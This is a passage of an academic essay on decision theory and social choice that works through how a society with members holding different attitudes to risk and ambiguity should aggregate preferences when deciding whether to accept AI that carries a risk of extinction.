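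Ben and Carla show why the three cannot all hold. They have the same income and the same expectations of AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 4.9%, so that Ben is indifferent between AI and no AI, while Carla prefers no AI. They rank the three possible outcomes alike, so if risk attitudes are irrelevant without risk, they are equally well off in each outcome. By statewise dominance, going ahead with AI is then as good for Carla as for Ben. Life without AI is also as good for her as for him. Because Ben is indifferent between the two options, they are equally good for him, and therefore for Carla. But she prefers life without AI, so it must be better for her, which is a contradiction.

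The proof rules out ignoring Carla's caution when judging each outcome but using it when weighing the outcomes against one another. If her caution makes no difference to how well off she is in any outcome, statewise dominance implies that it makes no difference before the outcome is known either.

The puzzle also arises for whole societies. Fleurbaey and Zuber compare societies whose members all have the same attitude to risk, and apply the Pareto condition only when, in each possible outcome, everyone is equally well off. This removes the objection that a risk everyone accepts may lead to inequality, but the contradiction remains. The restricted condition still covers a risk of extinction shared by people with equal incomes.

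### Ways out and their costs

If society gives up statewise dominance, it can replace each person's prospect with the sure outcome that the person finds equally good, and compare those outcomes. Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example with two equally likely states. A cautious person with utility √x has an income of 10,000 in the first state and 40,000 in the second, while a risk-neutral person has 9,000 and 37,000. The cautious person is richer in both states. But the cautious person finds the prospect as good as a sure income of 22,500, and the risk-neutral person's equivalent is 23,000, so society judges the cautious person worse off.

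This can lead to plans that society knows it will regret. Suppose an education programme would make future people less risk averse but slightly poorer whatever happens. Society might adopt it because it raises the sure income that is as good as their risky one, even though everyone knows the programme will look harmful once the uncertainty is resolved. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the least attractive solution.

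Society could instead stop deferring to people's attitudes to risk and judge everyone's prospects with a single utility function. If it used Ben's, it would conclude that AI with a 3% risk of extinction is good for Carla, who rejects it. Fleurbaey and Zuber call this disrespectful unless there is reason to distrust people's attitudes to risk. They know of no theory that settles which attitude society should use, but they suggest either an average of people's own attitudes, as Dietrich does, or neutrality about risks in well-being.

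The remaining option is to let attitudes to risk count even when nothing is uncertain. A society must do this if it keeps both of Harsanyi's conditions and gives weight to more than one person. It must then decide whether caution makes a person better or worse off. Under relative utilitarianism caution is an advantage, since life without AI counts as 98.1 for Carla and only 65 for Ana. *Fair Utilitarianism* treats it as a burden, so that a cautious person who has been lucky is still worse off than a bolder person with the same income.

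Cibinel doubts that caution in itself makes a person better or worse off. Suppose we know someone is in pain, and we care only about how well off they are. We would rather learn that they are cautious and in less pain than that they are risk-seeking and in more pain. If attitudes to risk were part of well-being, a large enough difference in attitude could outweigh the difference in pain. Cibinel admits that the argument is not conclusive, but it counts against treating caution as a burden in itself.

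Cibinel also points out that attitudes to risk could affect how society ranks outcomes without affecting anyone's well-being. The risk-priority view works this way, but it sometimes favours one person over another who would gain just as much. Another possibility is a unanimity rule, which ranks one outcome above another only if everyone preferred the choice that led to it. Suppose everyone prefers AI with a 1% risk of extinction to life without AI, and extinction follows. The unanimity rule would rank that extinction above a future in which people went without AI and survived.

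## What if people do not maximise expected utility?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every member of society obeys the expected-utility axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a set of choices in which many people do not. A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and four gambles pay as follows:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
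| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B is certain to make them rich. They also tend to prefer C to D, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize in C is much larger. These preferences violate independence. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Someone who obeys independence and prefers B to A must therefore prefer D to C.

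### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such preferences can be rational, and sets out a theory that allows them in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017). To value a gamble, we list its outcomes from worst to best. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least. We then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. If the utilities are u₁ to uₙ in rising order, and qₖ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome k, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

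REU = u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(qₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The person's risk function, r, equals 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the person is cautious, because an 80% chance of a benefit has a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance has a weight of 0.09.

In Buchak's example, someone with a dull job that has a utility of 4 considers joining a start-up. The start-up offers a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than staying. With r(q) = q², its REU is

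1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1,

so the person stays. The same risk function can explain the choices in Allais's lottery. If $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, B has an REU of 1 and A 0.990, while C has 0.020 and D 0.012.

Because the risk function represents caution, utility is free to measure how good each outcome is for the person.

### The individual cutoff

Suppose extinction has utility 0, life without AI has utility s, and AI that goes well has utility g. Going ahead at a risk p of extinction has an REU of r(1 − p) × g, so a person prefers to go ahead as long as r(1 − p) is greater than s/g. If s/g is 0.9, someone who maximises expected utility accepts any risk below 10%. Someone with r(q) = q² needs the chance of survival to be above √0.9, or 94.9%, so their cutoff is 5.1%.

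Buchak considers a wide range of risk functions reasonable, but not all of them. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Then r(½) is one-sixth. For a risk function of the form qᵏ, this makes k about 2.6 and the cutoff 4.0%.

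We cannot tell from a cutoff of 5.1% whether someone squares probabilities or maximises expected utility with s = 94.9 and g = 100, but the two kinds of people vote differently in some cases. Suppose the risk is 6%, which both refuse. Now add a 50% chance that a court will overrule the voters and order a perfectly safe version of AI. The expected-utility maximiser still votes against the risky programme, as independence requires. For the person who squares probabilities, voting against it has a value of 90 + ¼ × 10 = 92.5. Voting for it gives a 97% chance of the good future, which has a value of 0.97² × 100 = 94.1, so this person now votes for it.

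Harsanyi's proof fails for this person because their value for a coin toss between two lotteries need not be halfway between their values for the two lotteries.

### Blessenohl's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl pointed out a further difficulty that arises when people's attitudes to risk differ. As Cibinel (2022) describes it in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, someone choosing for others must sometimes take either an option that everyone ranks below another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another.

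Suppose an AI programme will run in either Mina's town or Otto's. It is equally likely to succeed, which would leave the person who lives there with a well-being of 100, or fail, which would leave them with 40. The person in the other town gets a fixed payment, which is a little larger if the programme runs in Otto's town. Mina is neutral about risk, and Otto has the risk function r(q) = q².

| Programme in | If it succeeds | If it fails | Value to Mina | Value to Otto |
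|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina's town | Mina 100, Otto 60 | Mina 40, Otto 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Otto's town | Mina 65, Otto 100 | Mina 65, Otto 40 | 65 | 55 |

Mina and Otto both prefer the programme to run in Mina's town, but total well-being is 5 higher if it runs in Otto's town, whether it succeeds or fails. In each case, one person has the same well-being, 100 or 40, as someone would have if the programme ran in Mina's town, and the other person has 65 instead of 60. A utilitarian and an egalitarian can therefore agree that the outcome is better with the programme in Otto's town, provided neither cares which person has which level of well-being.

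A similar case exists whenever two people value the same gamble differently. Mina values the programme at 70 and Otto values it at 55, so any two fixed payments between 55 and 70 will produce the conflict, as long as Mina gets the larger one when Otto has the gamble.

The dilemma arises over how to share out AI's smaller risks, such as who will lose their job or whose town will host an untested system. A shared risk of extinction does not produce it by itself, because going ahead with AI could turn out better or worse than going without it, and nobody can hold a safe payment while everyone else dies.

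### Nissan-Rozen's trilemma

The philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen presents a closely related problem in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* as a conflict between three principles:

- **The Common Principle.** If one option is certain to bring a higher total, distributed more equally, it is better.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** If one option is better for each person before the outcome is known, it is better.
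- **Pluralism.** The weight a person gives an outcome may differ from its probability.

In Nissan-Rozen's example, two states are equally likely. Option A gives one person 0 in the first state and 7 in the second, and gives the other person 2.7 in both. Option B gives each of them 1.9 in the first state and 4.9 in the second. The first person is risk neutral and values A at 3.5 and B at 3.4. The second squares the probability of getting more than the worst outcome, and values A at 2.7 and B at 2.65. A is therefore better for both people, even though B has a higher total in both states and divides it equally.

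Narrowing the range of permissible attitudes does not help much. As long as one person may be risk neutral, Nissan-Rozen can construct such a case for any other person who gives two equally likely states unequal weights. We could go further and require everyone to share the same cautious attitude, which Nissan-Rozen says would remove the trilemma within Buchak's theory. That is true if the better option divides everything equally, as B does, but not in general. Mogensen gives an example that shows why. Here it involves two people, Pia and Raj, who both have the preferences that Allais described:

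| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Pia $1m, Raj $0 | Pia $5m, Raj $1m | Pia $0, Raj $1m |
| F | Pia $1m, Raj $0 | Pia $1m, Raj $5m | Pia $1m, Raj $0 |

E gives Pia gamble A and Raj gamble D, while F gives Pia B and Raj C, so both prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F lead to the same two incomes, differing at most in who gets which. If we make everyone in E very slightly better off and move a tiny amount of well-being from the richer person to the poorer one, E is certain to bring a higher total and a more equal distribution, yet both people still prefer F.

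A society that is as cautious as its members does no better. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020), everyone gives the worse of two equally likely outcomes three-quarters of the weight. Society gives the worse-off of two people three-quarters of the weight too, and treats risks in the result the same way:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value to society |
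|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy J | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 |
| Policy K | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 |

Society chooses J, although K is better for both Cat and Dan. Nebel points out that K gives each of them at least as good a chance as J of reaching any level of well-being, so no plausible attitude to risk would favour J. Society avoids K because society's score could be 29 or 39, but neither person faces that risk.

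### Ways out

One response is to give up ex ante Pareto and stop deferring to people's attitudes to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three policies for someone who chooses for others: use any rational attitude to risk, use one required attitude, or defer to the attitudes of those others. Deference leads naturally to the Pareto condition, so anyone who rejects deference can avoid the dilemma. Common practice does not settle whether to defer. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's choices for others had little relation to their predictions of what those others would choose.

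Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue against deferring to people's risk attitudes in most cases. On Buchak's theory, a person's risk function expresses a judgment about how to pursue their goals, not a fact about what is good for them. So a policymaker who wants to serve people's interests has little reason to adopt their risk functions, unless acting as their elected representative or legal proxy. This exception is important for AI, because governments that set limits on its risks often act as elected representatives.

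Cibinel's 2022 article bases deference on the complaints that each person could raise, but drops welfarism, the view that only people's well-being determines how good an outcome is. This offers a way out of the dilemma. If the programme runs in Otto's town, he has a complaint about bearing a risk he would have refused, and his complaint may count against the outcome even if the programme succeeds. The option with 5 more units of well-being is then no longer sure to turn out better.

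In later work, Cibinel shows the drawbacks of this way out. One theorem states that, given dominance and impartiality, every welfarist theory must sometimes override a unanimous preference, even if everyone is rational, has the same evidence and cares only about their own welfare. Another states that the alternatives all have one of two faults. Some fail to respect the value of welfare, like the unanimity rule that can rank extinction above survival. Others favour people for their attitude to risk even when no risk is present, as the risk-priority view favours Hana over Ivo. The second fault seems easier to accept, but a society that accepted it would have to tell Ivo that he gets less because of his attitude to gambles he is not facing.

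### One ranking for everyone

McCarthy and colleagues' theorem does not require expected utility. It avoids differences in attitude by using one ranking of prospects for everyone. That ranking determines exactly one impartial ranking for society. Society compares lotteries as if it were choosing for one person with an equal chance of being anyone.

As in Hayashi's example, people's caution about risk then makes society averse to inequality. Policy X raises Dora's utility from 1 to 1.5 and Emil's from 1 to 1.05 if AI goes well. If both maximise expected utility and have equal weights, the social cutoff is 21.6%. If both have r(q) = q² and society adds up their REUs, the cutoff falls to 11.4%. On McCarthy and colleagues' approach it falls to 7.3%, because society also gives less weight to the part of the gain that only Dora receives.

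This approach still conflicts with unanimity. Someone with an equal chance of being Pia or Raj would face the same prospect under E as under F, so society is indifferent between E and F even though Pia and Raj both prefer F. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, a strong form of the Pareto condition is essentially equivalent to independence. A society that respects unanimity in every case therefore ends up with something very close to expected utility.

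### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

So far caution has lowered the cutoff, because extinction was the worst possible outcome. If humanity might survive in a state worse than extinction, caution can have the opposite effect. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew develops this possibility in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). The argument has five steps:

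1. Utilitarianism identifies the best outcomes, but it does not determine how to weigh risks in pursuing them.
2. A risk-sensitive theory such as Buchak's is the right theory of how to weigh them.
3. When a choice might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones.
4. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.
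5. With a cautious enough risk function, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a larger chance of a wonderful one.

Together these imply that we should try to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. To support the third step, Pettigrew describes eight roped climbers who agree about the value of reaching the summit and the danger of a fall. Five would go on and three would turn back. Their leader cannot consult them, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

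For the last step, Pettigrew uses a model with four futures. One unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last column shows the weight of each future for someone with r(q) = q^1.5:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
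| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one has nearly five times the weight under REU. Suppose a donation can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the other three probabilities changing in proportion. Lowering the chance gains about a billion excellent years of life by expected utility. Under REU, doing nothing is better than lowering the chance, and raising it is best.

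This takes only moderate caution. Someone with this risk function finds a 50% chance of 100 units about as good as a sure 35, and would have an AI cutoff of 6.8%, compared with 10% for a risk-neutral person. In the model, the ranking reverses once the exponent exceeds about 1.41. Pettigrew found that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it depends on other guesses. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction would again be best if the miserable future were a tenth as likely, or if the happy one were three times as valuable. Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, and expects many readers to see the argument as a reason to reject its utilitarian premises.

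### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen objects to the way the third step combines people's attitudes. The reply runs as follows:

1. The reason to defer to people's attitudes is that we should be able to justify the risks we impose to each person who bears them.
2. There are two ways to defer. We can add up well-being in each outcome and apply a shared risk function to the total, or work out each person's REU and add those up. With expected utility the two methods agree, but with caution they can disagree.
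3. Pettigrew uses the total. In the case of Pia and Raj, that method is indifferent between E and F, although both people prefer F.
4. A principle based on justification to each person should favour F, so it has to add up individual REUs.
5. That sum does not exist when we choose between futures with different people in them. Someone who never exists in one of the possible outcomes has no level of well-being there, and therefore no REU.

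If the reply succeeds, respect for people's attitudes cannot support hastening extinction, because the relevant principle breaks down in exactly that choice.

Mogensen considers several repairs. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but they would be a tiny fraction of the people in the long-run future. We could give non-existence a well-being of 0, which Mogensen does not find credible. Or, for each possible population, we could calculate each person's REU on the assumption that this population exists and add these up, then apply the risk function to the totals.

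This last repair can imply that adding a happy person makes a gamble worse. In an example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, three states are equally likely and everyone has r(q) = q². Each state has a different population, and total well-being is 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble has a value of 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Suppose we add one person with a well-being of 1 in the third state. The second and third states then contain the same people, so under the rule we first value each person's prospects across those two states. Two of them have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5 each, and the newcomer has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so the value of the whole gamble falls to 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56, although nobody is worse off in any state.

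In a reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew argues that we have to justify our choice of risk function to people, but not the decision it leads to. Utilitarianism leaves the risk function open, just as it leaves open which probabilities to use when reasonable people disagree. If everyone objects that they preferred another option, we can answer that they were thinking of their own well-being while we were thinking of the total.

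Mogensen finds this answer unpersuasive in the case of Pia and Raj. A chooser who picks E can say that it was best, or tied for best, according to the risk function they share. But E would be best or tied for best under any other risk function too, so the choice is not sensitive to their attitudes to risk. This seems right, and it leaves little reason to consult people about risk if we will then ignore what they all want.

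Pettigrew's paper also makes a weaker argument, which relies on the chooser's own caution instead of deference to others, and Mogensen's reply does not affect it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a practical objection to both arguments. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from that future to a good one than to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that extinction is unlikely to happen voluntarily, and that trying to cause it through war or disease could make lasting misery more likely.

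Deferring to living people avoids the problem of variable populations, because Ana, Ben and Carla will have existed whether AI goes well or kills everyone. Each therefore has a well-defined REU. If all three kept their utilities but squared the probability of survival, and AI that goes well counted equally for each, the social cutoff would fall from 13.9% to 7.2%. Pettigrew's method and Mogensen's give the same figure here, because extinction would kill all three together.

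## What if the probability of catastrophe is itself unknown?

In the examples so far, everyone has agreed on one probability of extinction. With AI, even experts disagree widely. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) uses AI as an opening example, in which some experts expect large benefits, for instance in medicine, while others fear lost jobs, lost privacy and even human extinction. Ana, Ben and Carla's society would accept a risk of up to 13.9%, but it also needs a rule for when the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

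### Ambiguity aversion and the maxmin rule

One answer is to take the midpoint, 10.5%, and go ahead, but many people treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. In a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

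Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "ambiguity", and they call the preference for known probabilities "ambiguity aversion". Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, count ambiguity aversion among the best-known regularities in how people choose. It differs from the caution in Buchak's theory, which also applies when the probabilities are known.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a simple model of ambiguity aversion called the maxmin rule. A person holds a range of probabilities, works out an option's expected utility at each one, and judges the option by the lowest result. If someone thinks the second urn holds between 30% and 70% red balls, a bet on either colour is worth the same to them as a 30% chance of $100, which is less than the 50% chance the first urn offers.

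The expected utility of AI, (1 − p)g, falls as the probability of extinction, p, rises, so it is lowest at the highest p a person considers possible. A person who follows the maxmin rule compares that p with the same cutoff as before, 1 − s/g.

Only the top of the range affects the decision, which can seem extreme. Someone with a cutoff of 13.9% would treat a range of 1%–20% exactly like a known risk of 20%, and so refuse AI. If new research narrowed the range to 9%–13%, the same person would accept AI, even though the midpoint would have risen from 10.5% to 11%.

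### Why worst cases do not add up

Even if everyone follows the maxmin rule, society may not be able to add up people's utilities and follow the rule too, because different people can have different worst cases.

Suppose Dora and Emil work in different industries. An AI programme will favour one of the industries, and both people think the chance that it favours Dora's is between 20% and 80%. This example leaves extinction aside for now. Dora and Emil can leave the gains unshared, or agree in advance to share them, which costs a little but gives each of them a utility of 1.2.

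| | If AI favours Dora's industry | If AI favours Emil's industry | Value by the maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, without sharing | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Emil, without sharing | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| Total, without sharing | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Each person, with sharing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total, with sharing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Dora's worst case is a 20% chance that AI favours her industry, which gives her 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 1.14. Emil's worst case is an 80% chance of the same event. Both would rather share. But the total without sharing is 2.55 whichever industry gains, so a society that adds up utilities faces no ambiguity. Emil's gains offset Dora's losses in the sum, although neither benefits personally from this. Society therefore prefers not to share, against the wishes of both.

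Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, proved that this problem is general. They assume that individuals and society can rank all options consistently, obey expected utility when probabilities are known, and satisfy a weak form of dominance. They also assume Independent Prospects, which means that for each person there is some choice that matters only to them. If society then follows every unanimous strict preference, the value it gives an option must be a weighted sum of the values people give it. If two or more people have positive weights, they must all be neutral about ambiguity. Someone who is averse to ambiguity therefore has either no weight or all of it.

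The proof has three steps, which Dora and Emil can illustrate:

1. By an argument like Harsanyi's, the Pareto condition makes society's value for each option a weighted sum of Dora's value and Emil's.
2. In choices that matter only to Dora, society must follow her, so it must be as averse to ambiguity as she is. The same is true of Emil.
3. Now add a second programme that favours Emil's industry whenever the first favours Dora's, and the reverse. To Dora, each programme is worth 1.14, or 2.28 for both. If she knew which industry each would favour, they would be worth 1.5 + 1.05 = 2.55. Ambiguity therefore costs her 0.27, which is the gap between her two outcomes, 0.45, times the width of the range, 0.6. Emil loses the same amount, so by step 1 society must lose 0.54. But by step 2, society's loss is 0.6 times the gap between its own utilities for the two outcomes. Both are 2.55, so the loss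 is zero.

The two answers agree only if the range has zero width, meaning Dora and Emil have a single probability in mind. If the weights are unequal, the proof uses a different pair of outcomes, between which society is indifferent but the two people are not.

Dora and Emil hold the same range of probabilities throughout, so disagreement about probabilities does not cause the failure. This makes the result harder to avoid than an older one, in which the preferences of people who maximise expected utility can be combined under the Pareto condition if they share a probability, but not if their probabilities differ. Gajdos and colleagues also give an example of the same failure in another popular model, in which people average over the possible probabilities but dislike the variation between them.

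### A catastrophe that everyone shares

A choice between AI and no AI avoids the problem if extinction is the only uncertainty. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all think the risk is between 1% and 20%, and AI that goes well has a utility of 100 for each of them:

| Probability of extinction | Each person's value for AI | Total with AI | Total without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 258.2 |
| 10.5% | 89.5 | 268.5 | 258.2 |
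| 20% | 80 | 240 | 258.2 |

All three people have the same worst case, a 20% risk, because extinction would kill them together. No one's gain would offset another's loss, so the total of the three worst cases equals the worst case of the total. Society refuses AI because the 20% risk exceeds its cutoff, which is still 13.9%. It would have accepted AI at the midpoint risk of 10.5%.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less cautious rule, which gives some weight to an option's worst value and the rest to its best. Here, society would go ahead if the worst value had less than about 68% of the weight.

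However, the caution has to come from the members. If everyone had a cutoff of 15% and was content to use the midpoint, a society that looked only at the 20% would overrule them all, as would a regulator who adds a separate safety margin.

The original problem returns when people are also unsure who will gain. Suppose AI carries an extinction risk of 1% to 20% and has a 20% to 80% chance of favouring Dora's industry, and Dora and Emil have no agreement to share the gains. Each has a utility of 1 without AI. In the worst case for either person, AI gives a utility of 0.8 × 1.14 = 0.91, so both refuse it. But their total utility with AI is at least 0.8 × 2.55 = 2.04, which is more than the 2 they have without it, so a society that applies the maxmin rule to the sum goes ahead. Dora and Emil would each accept AI only if the top of the extinction range were below 12.3%, while society would accept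 it up to 21.6%, so society is less cautious than either of them.

### Giving up dominance

Gajdos and colleagues show that society can keep the Pareto condition by adding up people's worst-case values instead of finding the worst case of the sum. Dora and Emil's society then has the same 12.3% cutoff as they do. Nothing changes for Ana, Ben and Carla.

This society's preferences violate statewise dominance. It prefers sharing the gains, because 1.2 + 1.2 is more than 1.14 + 1.14. Yet it knows that sharing will make the total lower whichever industry AI favours, and if it knew which industry that was, it would choose not to share.

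Gajdos and colleagues mention another rule that respects unanimity, under which society's value for an option is the lowest value that any member gives it. The resulting risk cutoff depends entirely on how we compare different people's values. If life without AI counts as 1 for everyone, Carla always gives AI the lowest value, so society's cutoff is the same as hers, 1.9%. If AI that goes well counts as 100 for everyone, Ana gives life without AI the lowest value, so society's cutoff is the same as hers, 35%.

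### Respecting fewer agreements

Most of the other repairs weaken the Pareto condition. *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) starts with people who each have a single probability and maximise expected utility. Their disagreement about probabilities creates ambiguity for society, which follows the maxmin rule.

Suppose Ana thinks the risk of extinction is 20%, Ben 2% and Carla 1%. Each number is below that person's own cutoff, so all three want AI. But Ben and Carla would refuse it if they accepted Ana's estimate. Mongin called agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs spurious unanimity, and argued that society has little reason to respect it. According to *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016), the condition behind Alon and Gayer's result counts an agreement only if everyone would still agree after adopting anyone else's probabilities.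 Society may therefore refuse AI in this example.

Under Alon and Gayer's conditions, society takes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the range of probabilities it considers contains only weighted averages of theirs. If everyone agreed on 10%, society would use 10% and add no ambiguity of its own. If members' estimates are 20%, 2% and 1%, the range can be as wide as 1% to 20% or as narrow as a single probability. If society keeps every estimate, it has to allow for a 20% risk and refuses AI. It accepts AI if it uses the plain average, 7.7%.

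Danan and colleagues allow individuals to have ranges too. They count only a person's unambiguous preferences, which hold at every probability in that person's range. With a range of 1% to 20%, Ana unambiguously prefers AI, because even 20% is below her cutoff of 35%. Ben and Carla have no unambiguous preference, because whether they prefer AI depends on which probability is right. Their preferences are therefore incomplete, and society's may be as well.

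The paper's own example is climate policy. The French government might put the chance of 4°C of warming at 10% to 50%, and the British government at 40% to 60%. Danan and colleagues propose two conditions:

- **Unambiguous Pareto.** If everyone unambiguously prefers one option, society does too. Given Independent Prospects, society may then use only probabilities that every member with a positive weight finds plausible, here 40% to 50%.
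- **Common-taste Pareto.** Society has to follow an unambiguous agreement only when everyone has the same utilities for the outcomes at stake, apart from their zero and unit. Society may then use any probability between the lowest and highest that anyone finds plausible, here 10% to 60%.

In both cases society still adds up weighted utilities. The common-taste condition would cover a choice between two AI designs that each lead either to extinction or to the same good future, since everyone prefers the safer design. It would not cover the choice between AI and no AI, because Ana, Ben and Carla place present life at different points between extinction and the good future.

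Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, point out that these conditions do not account for people who cannot make up their minds. They add a dual condition, under which society must not find one option at least as good as another if nobody does.

At full strength, the dual condition is too demanding. Kurata and Nakamura describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one state of the world, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70, and in the other state it is the reverse. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%. At some probabilities in this range the reform is worth up to 10 to Ann, and at others it is worth up to 10 to Bob, so neither of them finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the dual condition, society can't find the status quo at least as good either, even though the reform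 lowers total utility by 40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under the full condition, either society counts only one person's tastes, or all the people whose tastes it counts share a single exact probability.

This problem disappears if the dual condition applies only where tastes agree. If everyone has the same range of probabilities, this restricted condition and common-taste Pareto together require society to keep the whole range, including the most pessimistic estimates.

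The table shows what the conditions allow in two cases. In the first, everyone has a range of 1% to 20%. In the second, Ana's range is 1% to 10%, Ben's 5% to 20% and Carla's 8% to 30%. The decisions are those of a society that has a cutoff of 13.9% and follows the maxmin rule:

| Condition | Same range for everyone | Different ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous Pareto | Any part of 1%–20%; may accept or refuse | Any part of 8%–10%; accepts |
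| Common-taste Pareto | Any part of 1%–20%; may accept or refuse | Any part of 1%–30%; may accept or refuse |
| Common-taste Pareto and its dual | All of 1%–20%; refuses | All of 8%–10%, and as much of 1%–30% as it likes; may accept or refuse |

Unambiguous Pareto can make society surprisingly willing to take risks. Carla thinks the risk might be 30%, but society ignores everything above 10% because Ana does. If Ana were certain that the risk was 9%, society would have to be certain of that too, or give her no weight. If Carla's range began at 12%, it would not overlap with Ana's, so society would have to give no weight to at least one of them.

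None of these conditions requires the maxmin rule. A society that puts the probability of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, with a cutoff of 13.9%, has no unambiguous preference about AI but still has to decide. Danan and colleagues show that nearly any consistent way of deciding amounts to choosing a degree of caution for each option, which sets the option's value between its worst and best expected utility. The maxmin rule is the most cautious choice, and they compare it to the precautionary principle.

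These repairs also help little in Dora and Emil's case. When both the extinction risk and the favoured industry are ambiguous, neither has an unambiguous preference about AI, so even unambiguous Pareto does not apply. The total is higher with AI at every probability in their shared ranges, so society unambiguously prefers to go ahead. If Dora and Emil each resolve the ambiguity by the maxmin rule, both oppose going ahead, but society still prefers it.

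Pivato and Tchouante, in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, restrict the Pareto condition in another way, applying it only to gambles on events whose probabilities nearly everyone agrees on, such as a long series of coin tosses. This weaker condition is enough to show that society must add up utilities, even if people have very different attitudes to ambiguity. But it does not determine what probability of extinction society should use.

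### Degrees of plausibility

In the models of Danan and colleagues, a person either finds a probability plausible or rules it out. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for degrees. Each probability p has a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. A person finds option f at least as good as option g if, at every p,

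expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g.

An implausible probability therefore has to favour g by a wide margin before it counts against f.

This flexibility makes agreement harder. Nakamura proves that, under the ordinary Pareto condition and Independent Prospects, society can give everyone a positive weight only if at least one probability is most plausible to everyone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all consider risks from 1% to 20% possible, but Ana finds 5% most plausible, Ben 6% and Carla 7%. Although they almost agree, society can give weight to only one of them. Its cutoff would be 35%, 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on whom it chose.

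Weakening the Pareto condition does not necessarily remove the restriction. Nakamura derives the same restriction from two modest requirements: society follows unanimous rankings of sure outcomes, and it follows each person's preferences in choices that affect only that person. Whether another reasonable weakening would work is an open question.

### When every estimate may be wrong

A planner might also worry that none of the members' estimates is right. Mudekereza studies a planner who adds up utilities, obeys a version of common-taste Pareto, and wants policies that do well even if the estimates are mistaken. This planner adopts one person's probability and ignores every average of the members' probabilities.

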